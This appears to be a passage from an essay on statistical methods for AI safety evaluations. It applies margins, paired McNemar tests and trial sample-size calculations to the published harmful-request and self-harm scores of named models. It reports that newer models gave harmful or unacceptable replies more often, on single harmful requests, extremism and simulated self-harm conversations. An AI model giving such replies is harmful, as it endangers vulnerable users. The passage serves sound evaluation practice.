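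With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, the new model scored 94%, with a margin of 7 points. By the same rough calculation, the prompt raised the score by 34 points, with an interval of about 18 to 50. The evidence here that the prompt changed the score is much stronger than the evidence that the two models differ.

A decline is just as clear from the margins. The new model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of single harmful requests, with a margin of 0.73 points, compared with 97.09% and a margin of 0.20 points for Mythos 5. The drop is 2.4 points, with an interval of roughly 1.7 to 3.2. In relative terms, failures rose by 83%. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately conservative and that many of the flagged replies discouraged the dangerous behaviour but gave too much detail.

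OpenAI has also started to report significance tests. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses an exact paired McNemar test to compare the new model with GPT-5.3 Instant, and marks significant declines for gore and sexual content. It calls the models "comparable" in the other categories, meaning that the differences were not significant. But acceptable replies on extremism fell from 100% to 94.3%, and every published score for that category is consistent with a test of 53 prompts. If so, three prompts got worse and none improved, which gives a P value of 0.25. With no improvements, at least six prompts would have to get worse for this test to detect a decline, a drop of more than 11 points. An equivalence test would prevent the mistake of calling the models comparable on that evidence.

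In the same system card, OpenAI concludes from overlapping confidence intervals that models don't differ meaningfully on a test of gender bias. As in the running example, overlap doesn't rule out a significant paired difference.

By August 2026, OpenAI had reported a significant decline in acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share fell from 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate tripled. OpenAI said it had seen no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

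That reassurance depends on the size of the online trial, which OpenAI did not publish. In its November 2025 report, OpenAI had warned that such trials give wide error bars because they are small and bad replies are rare. Suppose that 0.05% of messages involve suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, and that the old model handles 5% of those badly. The old model would then give 25 bad replies per million messages. Even with perfect detection and independent messages, a trial would need about 0.9 million messages per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. To have the same chance of detecting a 30% increase, it would need about 8 million per model.
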